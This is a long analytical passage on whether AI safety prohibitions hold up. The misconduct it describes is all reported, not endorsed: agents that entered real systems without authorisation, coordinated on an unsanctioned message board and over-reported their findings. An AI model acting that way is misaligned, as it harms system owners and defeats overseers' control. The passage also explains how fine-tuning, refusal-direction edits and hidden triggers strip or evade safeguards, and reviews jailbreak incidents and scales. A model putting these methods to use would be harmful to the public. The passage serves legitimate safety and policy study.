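The last two rows may be the most awkward for developers, because nobody involved intended harm. A school that fine-tunes a chatbot on homework questions could weaken its refusals without noticing. Qi and colleagues suggest that learning something new may erase a network's earlier training, and that training a model to be more helpful may work against training it to refuse. Refusals about malware and fraud were among those that weakened most.

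As in many jailbreak studies, these rates measure willingness to answer across a wide range of subjects, not useful help with weapons.

A second experiment from the same month showed that larger models were no safer. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned what was then the most capable open-weight model. They used low-rank adaptation, a standard method that saves memory by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. With one processor and less than $200, they cut refusals on their own set of 783 harmful requests from 744 to 5. The model also refused far fewer requests to infringe copyright, which their training examples did not cover. Its scores on two general tests rose by one percentage point each, so the attack did not measurably reduce its ability.

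*Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training for even less money, taking five minutes and under $0.50 for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, and 45 minutes and under $2.50 for the 70-billion-weight version. Most attackers would pay less still, because one person can do the fine-tuning and share the result as a file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone can attach to their own copy of the model.

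### Why so little training is enough

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared models before and after safety training. They gave both versions a harmful request and the first part of a harmful answer, then measured how far the two disagreed about the next token:

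$$D_k = \sum_w P_{\text{after}}(w)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{after}}(w)}{P_{\text{before}}(w)}$$

Here $k$ is the position in the answer and $w$ runs over every possible next token. $D_k$ is zero if the training changed nothing at that position. In Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, $D_k$ was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

A text that starts with a refusal rarely goes on to comply. When the researchers made a Llama 2 model without safety training begin its answers with an apologetic refusal, its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Training can therefore achieve a good safety score by making such openings likely and changing little else. The usual training methods don't prevent this. People who write example answers don't begin by complying with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces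 the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover.

Fine-tuning then needs to change only a few tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured the attack success rate during training. It rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's behaviour changed most at the start of its answers.

This suggests two remedies. The first is to train the model on answers that begin with harmful text and turn into refusals. The researchers found that this made models more robust to some common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes another training method with a similar effect. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, it suppressed harmful text about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. The second remedy is to limit how far fine-tuning can move the probabilities of the first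 tokens. That could help a company that runs a fine-tuning service, but a person who has the weights can leave the limit out.

The other explanation concerns the model's internal activity. A model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, and a "direction" is a pattern of change in that list. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. In each model, they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. Erasing it made the models answer most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma, for instance, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that it might be dangerous.

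A small edit to the weights can make the same effect permanent, and it requires no harmful examples. After the edit, three of Alibaba's Qwen models gave harmful answers to 78% to 84% of 159 test requests. For Llama 2, the rate was 61% to 80% without Meta's standing safety instructions in the prompt and 4% to 23% with them. The higher figures are the relevant ones, because a person running a private copy decides what goes in the prompt.

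A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they correspond to different directions rather than a single one, and that some components of refusal remain after one direction is erased. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises research showing that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the signal to refuse it. A model can therefore comply with a request that it still represents as harmful. A company running its own service might detect that representation of harm and block the answer, much as Anthropic's probe does, but it cannot do this when the model runs on somebody else's computer.

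If refusal has several components, developers may be able to make it harder to remove with this kind of edit, which hobbyists call "abliteration". *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent open-weight models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, with their predecessors. According to its full title, the answer is "not uniformly".

Both explanations imply that the dangerous knowledge remains in the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that the model keeps. Safety training is itself fine-tuning, so an attacker who removes the wrapper recovers abilities that the developer has already trained into the model.

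### Screening what customers upload

A company that sells fine-tuning keeps the weights and sees the training data, so it has defences that the publisher of an open-weight model lacks, such as rejecting harmful examples. In 2023 OpenAI's screening stopped none of the attacks by Qi and colleagues. When they ran their 100 harmful requests through OpenAI's general moderation tool, it flagged 17. GPT-4 flagged all 100, so better screening was possible, but none of the tools they tried, including GPT-4, flagged the ten examples that taught obedience. The researchers informed OpenAI before publishing, and the company may have changed its service since.

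A company can also mix its own safety examples into each customer's data. With 100 of these added to the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. This was still well above the 1.8% measured before any fine-tuning.

Finally, the company can test the fine-tuned model before letting the customer use it. Qi and colleagues showed how an attacker might pass such a test. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they included a secret trigger. On the ordinary test, its harmfulness rate was 4.2%, close to the original model's, so a company that didn't know the trigger would have little reason to reject it. With the trigger, the rate was 63.3%.

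Better screening may not be enough, even in principle, if it judges one example at a time. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, built attacks in which every training example, and every later question and answer, is harmless on its own. There are usually many innocent ways to phrase a reply, and the choice among them can carry information, as in the hidden messages that Ball and colleagues studied. The attacks used replies collected from the model itself, so the text didn't look unusual either. A classifier that reads each answer separately would miss the hidden information for the same reason that the screening does.

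Davies and colleagues do not conclude that defence is impossible, and they want developers to work on defences without this limitation. For example, a company could look for patterns across a customer's whole dataset and history, or restrict fine-tuning to customers whose identity it has checked.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) criticises restrictions on open-weight models, arguing that limiting the distribution of weights leaves the underlying vulnerability untouched because fine-tuning also defeats the safeguards of commercial models. The premise is correct, but the conclusion ignores that a company hosting the model can withdraw a fine-tuned version, close the account and improve its screening. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, reviews much of the same evidence and notes that removing safeguards is far cheaper, and irreversible,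 once the weights are public.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported what they called emergent misalignment. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and the model then gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Other researchers produced the same effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports.

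Such a model may still refuse a direct request for something harmful, so the change is not simply a loss of refusals. A company that checks its customers' models with a list of forbidden requests could therefore pass one whose behaviour had worsened in other situations. That could matter for rules about what an agent does unprompted, such as breaking into computers or copying itself. However, answers to questions about power are only indirect evidence of how a model would act with tools.

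Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment also varied considerably from one test question to another. They could partly predict this variation from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. If that holds more widely, a company might be able to predict which questions to test after fine-tuning. For now, an inspector who samples a few questions may happen to choose ones where the model's behaviour has changed little.

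Users often inherit these problems from models that someone else fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) studies fine-tuned models shared on the website Hugging Face, and describes a supply-chain risk. An organisation may download a model that a third party has adapted for coding or security work, and use it without repeating the original developer's safety training. The developer's test results then come from an earlier model than the one in use.

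### Training a model to resist retraining

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The best-known attempt is a method called TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed. It rehearses the attack during training. At each round, the program takes the current weights $\theta$, simulates an attacker who fine-tunes them, and then adjusts the *original* weights so that the attack would have worked less well. It looks for weights that minimise

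$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{resist}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack $a$. The first term is small if the attacked model still performs badly on the forbidden subject. The second is small if the model still works normally when nobody has attacked it. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the two. Without the second term, the program could succeed by ruining the model.

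The choice of $L_{\text{resist}}$ mattered. An early version was designed to make the attacker's training go as badly as possible, but the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps, and the attack then recovered. A later version, which made the attacked model's predictions on the forbidden subject as uncertain as possible, impeded the simulated attack throughout.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They used up to 26 attacks, some different from those used in training, and reported that the safeguard could withstand hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, whereas earlier safeguards had failed after a handful.

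In an independent evaluation, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined several claims that safeguards are durable. They concluded that even testing these defences is extremely difficult, and that the tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this evaluation and another both found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. As in Nasr and colleagues' work on jailbreaks, a defence that withstands its inventors' attacks may fail against somebody else's. Qi and colleagues recommend that researchers limit their claims to well-defined attackers against whom they have rigorously tested the defence.

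*TamperBench* (2026) reports that studies of defences differ in their attacks, their assumptions about the attacker and what they measure, which makes comparisons between defences hard to trust. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, some with defences and some without.

An attacker may also avoid fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or its internal activity, which takes far fewer resources than changing the weights. It calls resistance to fine-tuning an incomplete notion of tamper resistance. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) makes the point more bluntly in its title.

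### Leaving the knowledge out

TAR is meant to block access to knowledge that a model already has. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, instead tried to keep models from acquiring the knowledge in the first place. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, after removing documents about weapons-related biology.

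Their filter starts with a list of technical terms. It keeps documents containing fewer than two of the terms, which make up more than 90% of the collection. The strict version removes all the others, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, which the researchers used for the final phase, a small classifier checks the flagged documents and restores those it classifies as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

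The researchers measured the result with a public multiple-choice test about pathogens and laboratory techniques. A program could score 46% on this test by always picking the longest answer, while random guessing should give 25%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably fall.

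The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text on the forbidden subjects. The models remained substantially resistant, whereas safeguards added after training had rarely survived more than a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, an established method that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous subjects, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

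The amount of attack training is large compared with earlier studies but small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two processors and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training, so an attacker could go much further and still need far fewer resources than building a new model would take. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the real obstacle would be finding good material. The public test and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous texts may be harder to assemble. The researchers also say that nobody yet understands how the effort put into collecting such texts relates to the attack's success.

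That obstacle may shrink as AI improves. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that if attackers have a model that can help with the engineering needed to defeat a safeguard, tamper resistance does little more than raise their costs.

Filtered models can still use information that they are given in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Filtering therefore offers little protection if the user can supply the source or the model can search the web. The researchers point out that the extra danger is limited, because a user who has the source could read it without the model. But a model may still help a novice by explaining or combining difficult documents.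 Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no defence or combination of defences in the study resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for inclinations. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a few documents, but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to comply from almost any text. If they are right, a developer could use filtering to support a prohibition on advice about biological weapons, but not one on defamation. A prohibition on hacking would probably be difficult to support this way too, because hacking uses the same skills as ordinary programming.

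The models were small, handled only text and scored about 50% on the standard version of the test even without filtering. The study doesn't establish whether a much more capable model would infer some of the missing facts from general biology.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers can also accept that users will remove the safeguards and assess what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), developers usually test whether a new model refuses unsafe prompts. The main flaw the paper identifies is that these tests examine only the released version.

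The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero and general ability stayed about the same. They then trained one copy, with access to a web browser, to be as capable as possible in biology, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking.

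The released model scored zero on a set of written questions about creating a biological threat because it refused to answer them. After the additional training, it scored higher than the researchers estimated human experts would. A regulator who tested only the released version would not have seen this ability. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also did worse than OpenAI's o3, a model whose weights the company had not released, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. The two were about equal in outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit.

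The training made little difference to the model's hacking performance. The model had not been refusing the test tasks before the training, and it mostly failed them for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches. Neither the model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI rates a model's dangerous capability in biology as "High" if the model can give novices meaningful help to create a known threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology or hacking even after the fine-tuning, and the company released it.

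This is much better evidence than a refusal test, but few developers seem to produce anything similar. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that developers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing their models' capabilities without safeguards. OpenAI was judging its own product, however, and its researchers list several reasons why they may have underestimated what the model could do. Their training data were limited, they gave the model only simple tools, and they did not put back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker using the same weights two years later, with better tools, would have none of these limits.

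OpenAI's filtering also seems to have achieved less than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. The company removed some hazardous text from the training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the resulting model with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but whose biology data had not been reduced in this way, and found no clear difference in biology scores.

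OpenAI argued, in part, that the release added little to existing dangers because other open-weight models already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. That may be a good reason to release a model, but it is irrelevant to whether the model obeys a prohibition. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level even if no single release appeared to make a difference.

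### What a developer can claim for each kind of release

These experiments do little to weaken a claim of compliance for a hosted model that customers cannot fine-tune. The weights in use are the ones the developer tested, provided that nobody steals them and the developer retests after its own updates. The main implication for the developer concerns jailbreaks, which it should expect if refusals depend on the first few words of an answer. In that case, it should not rely on safety training alone to support its claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may also use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed models, whose owners could monitor such experiments on their own systems.

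Once a developer sells fine-tuning, its claim has to cover every model that a customer could create. The hidden trigger shows that testing each new version, as well as the original, would not be enough. The developer would need to show that its screening, output classifiers and account monitoring together protect against a customer who spreads an attack over many harmless-looking examples, which none of these studies demonstrated. A developer could reasonably make a more modest claim by excluding weapons-related subjects from what its fine-tuned models may discuss, or by offering fine-tuning only to customers it has vetted.

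A claim about an open-weight model is close to worthless if it depends on the model refusing requests. Users have removed refusals from successive generations of models, and doing so now costs a few dollars or nothing. Later updates do not change the copies these users have made.

A claim that the model *cannot* do the forbidden thing would be easier to support. It would have to specify the attacker, for instance a team with a million dollars, a stated amount of relevant data and current tools, and report how much help the model gave after that team's strongest attack. Such a claim suits the narrower wording of the weapons prohibition, which forbids detailed, actionable assistance, because a model that lacks the necessary knowledge can't give that assistance even if it doesn't refuse. The test of gpt-oss does not quite meet this standard. It supports the conclusion that the model would not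 have given novices meaningful help, but the fine-tuned version still answered questions about biological threats better than the researchers' estimate for experts. *Deep Ignorance* comes closer to showing that a model lacks the knowledge, but the model it tested was too weak to be very useful.

Such a claim also weakens over time, because the weights stay the same while attackers get better data, better tools and other models to help them. As open-weight models become more capable, fewer developers will be able to make the claim truthfully. A developer whose model has the dangerous ability would have to keep the weights private or remove the ability before release.

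## Violations recorded in deployed systems

Incident records cover what systems have done outside attack studies, but only when someone noticed and reported it. People may still disagree about whether the system broke a rule, as they did in June 2026 over Claude Fable 5, one of the two models for which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* later reported no universal jailbreak.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

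Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic limited to a small group of trusted organisations that use it for defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable 5 was for the public, Anthropic added classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests. If the classifiers failed completely, any customer would have something close to Mythos 5.

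Before the release, the American and British governments, private firms and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak. They did find lesser ones. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's documentation for the model, which reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

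Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Shortly after 5 p.m. the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which required government approval before any foreign national in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

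The two sides describe that day differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix or withdraw the model and that the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to the company told Axios that officials had given no details of the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another source close to the company denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

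They also disagree about how much the bypass exposed. Officials told Fox Business that it gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the White House had asked the National Security Agency to help review the finding, and that the agency believed Fable 5's safeguards could be removed. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish its order, its reasons or the legal basis. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the agency had found anything beyond what Amazon's researchers had.

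Anthropic called the bypass minor. On 12 June it said that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. When it later tested other models on the same material, three weaker ones (Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8) also found the flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one flaw.

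These tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing rare. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because somebody might have used it to find vulnerabilities that Haiku and the others would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and officials say it did. Testing the technique on much harder targets would help settle the question, but neither side has published such a test.

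### The terms of its return

According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer has built a language model that complies without exception. Anthropic replied that no company could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. It argued that if every company had to withdraw a product over one narrow jailbreak, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

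The government eventually accepted less than full robustness to jailbreaks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited "significant progress" in a letter that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's announcement still said that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks was "probably impossible". In September Lutnick told Axios that the company had "done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

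The 99% figure describes one technique that Anthropic already knew about, and the company didn't give the number of trials behind it. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests from ordinary users during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't publish how many more.

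The new classifier made Fable 5 more obedient but may have changed little about what the public can obtain. When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so the user may still get much the same answer.

Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards the department had judged inadequate.

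The episode was more like a product recall than the licensing Russell wants. Nobody had to demonstrate anything before the model was released. Afterwards, a single reported bypass was enough to have it withdrawn from every customer, and restoring it took only a repair aimed at that bypass.

### What counted as a violation

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report when Anthropic showed it to her. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that network defenders normally ask, and that every AI model needs to answer them.

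In Anthropic's slightly different account, the technique did get past a safeguard, but the safeguard was blocking more than it needed to. The company sets its classifiers to refuse many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones slip through. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A "minor" jailbreak gets the model to answer requests within this margin, or sometimes ambiguous requests just beyond it. A "narrow harmful" jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

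The Amazon finding was a jailbreak in the usual sense, since it got past a safeguard. Whether the system also broke a prohibition depends on where the prohibited zone begins. Anthropic published a detailed answer only after Fable 5 had returned. It sorts hacking-related requests into four classes:

- Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply, which the classifiers are meant to block completely.
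- High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it. Anthropic expects to block this too, until it has better ways to identify legitimate professionals.
- Low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. The classifiers block a large share of these requests as part of the margin.
- Benign use, such as debugging, which they should allow.

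The vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers obtained fit the low-risk class, as Anthropic maintains, but the code for exploiting one of them is harder to place there. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, with no exception for exploits that other models could write. The company can reply that defenders use such code to confirm that a flaw is real, and that this exploit was trivial. On a plain reading of its own list, however, the exploit code was high-risk.

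The World Economic Forum's council proposed a red line against breaking into computers, which Fable 5 did not do. A regulator applying that red line would have found no violation, but one applying Anthropic's stricter product rules might have. The council also wanted red lines to hold across contexts and times, whereas the rule on vulnerabilities changes over time, because a vulnerability that only Fable 5 can find today moves into a lower class once a rival's model can find it.

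### Scales for rating a jailbreak

Governments and companies had no agreed way to rate such a finding. CNAS recommended that the US government judge each jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it works only in single exchanges or also in long agent tasks, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people can obtain the technique. In July Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had been developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

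The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, followed with a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The two drafts are very similar.

| What the score measures | Anthropic's scale | The Forum's draft |
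|---|---|---|
| How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | "Capability gain": a zero ends the scoring | "Capability gain": zero if existing tools do as well, 3 if the model performs much as it would without safeguards |
| How many kinds of attack it helps with | "Breadth": zero if it works on only one vulnerability | "Capability scope": 3 if it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories |
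| How much effort an attack then takes | "Ease of weaponization": higher if the model does more of the work | "Ease of deployment": 3 if a novice can carry out an automated attack with little effort |
| How easily an attacker can get the technique | "Discoverability": zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | "Ease of discovery": 3 if anyone can look it up |
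| Overall rating | CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) | Low to critical |

Anthropic adds its four scores to get a provisional level. Its staff may then raise the level, for example if one output reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. The Forum groups the first two scores as severity and the last two as likelihood, then combines the two groups. It also gives special weight to capability gain, which limits how far the other scores can move the rating.

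Both scales measure danger relative to what attackers can already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated severe. Today, a jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw rates zero because every vulnerability scanner detects it, although Anthropic notes that the model's behaviour is the same in both cases.

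This makes sense for deciding which problem to fix first, but it makes the scales unsuitable for judging compliance. A prohibition concerns the behaviour, so a model that writes ransomware breaks Anthropic's rule even if criminals can buy equally good ransomware elsewhere. A system could therefore violate its prohibitions every day and score zero each time. The Forum partly allows for this by insisting that a jailbreak scored zero can still be harmful, and that developers should deal with it through their ordinary policies.

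A jailbreak's rating can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to the model. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the maximum score if someone posts it online. A developer who leaves a jailbreak unrepaired because of its low rating is therefore relying on the technique staying secret.

By contrast, according to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft wants people to judge an incident's severity by its consequences, such as whether anyone gained unauthorised access, rather than by the technique. That works for incidents that have already happened, but it is less helpful to a developer who learns of a jailbreak before anyone has used it, when fixing it does the most good.

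Both scales cover only hacking. A jailbreak that unlocked advice on biological weapons would need another scale. "Capability gain" would be much harder to score on it, because testers can run an exploit to see whether it works but can't safely do the same with a recipe for a pathogen.

### Espionage with a programming agent

The Amazon researchers harmed nobody. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the main recorded case of harmful misuse in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company had detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers broke into a few of them. Anthropic said with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state.

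Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The agent sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret it had discovered, so the attackers had to check its results.

Claude's safety training should have made it refuse to take part. The attackers posed as a security firm testing its clients' defences and split the operation into tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Glukhov and colleagues had warned of such "mosaic prompts" in 2023.

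The prohibition on breaking into computers is easy to check afterwards, because the victims can say whether they gave permission. At the time, the model had only the user's word. In its later rules for Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledges that professionals routinely do much of the same work as criminals, and that the difference is who does it and with whose authorisation. It intends to block both until it can check this. This makes the prohibition easier to enforce but denies the tool to many honest security workers.

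Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it identified, informed the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It could do this because the model ran on Anthropic's servers, whereas an open-weight model would have run elsewhere.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers misused. Several security researchers complained that its report lacked the technical details others would need to confirm it. Anthropic's admission that its safeguards failed is still credible, since the company had little to gain by inventing it. There is more reason to doubt the estimate of how much the agent did alone, because it also advertises the product's abilities.

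Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 had described a similar case, in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment for not publishing it. Other claims of misuse are much less certain. In June 2026 the news outlet Semafor reported that the US government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the Fable 5 bypass. According to Nolan, Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter with it.

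### Intrusions that nobody requested

In the espionage campaign, people directed the agent towards its victims. In 2026, agents also entered real organisations' systems, although nobody had asked them to or jailbroken them.

The largest known case began on 11 July, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities. Over three days, some of the agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which runs the model-sharing website. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

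METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored and were less interested in stealing the answers.

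On 30 July Anthropic reported three similar incidents in its own testing, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) explains that the tests had been misconfigured and dated back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said it planned to work with METR on an independent review.

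In both companies' tests, hacking was part of the assignment. A model told to attack machines in an exercise may treat a real machine as part of the exercise. That might explain some of the behaviour without any wish to escape, but the access was still unauthorised, and the agents did not reliably recognise the limits of their permission.

These incidents are weaker evidence about the versions that customers use, because companies often remove some safeguards to test how well a model can hack. A developer could therefore argue that its commercial product, with all its protections, remains compliant. The owners of the affected systems would find this unconvincing, and so should a regulator, because the prohibition applies regardless of who runs the system or why.

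The incidents show that a company can believe its agents are confined when they are not. They don't refute the idea of enforcing this prohibition with a small, verified program outside the model, but a proof that the program works doesn't help if somebody connects the agent to a network that bypasses the program.

The Hugging Face figures don't establish a violation rate of about 58%, because the agents were exchanging messages and one agent's discovery could influence hundreds of others. Statistically, the incident is closer to a single event than to 700 independent ones. To estimate how often such events occur, an investigator would need to know the number of separate, comparable tests. Three incidents would be alarming in 100 tests and much less so in a million, although the harm to the affected organisations would be the same.

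Neither severity scale would give these intrusions a score. Both rate techniques that people use to defeat safeguards, and nobody used one here.

### What incident records leave out

The cases establish that violations occur, both when people deceive a system and when an agent exceeds its instructions. They also refute any claim that these particular systems always kept the prohibition on breaking into computers. They cannot provide a rate. Suppose that $N$ violations really happen, that someone detects each with probability $d$, and that whoever detects it discloses it with probability $r$. The expected number on record is

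$$N \times d \times r$$

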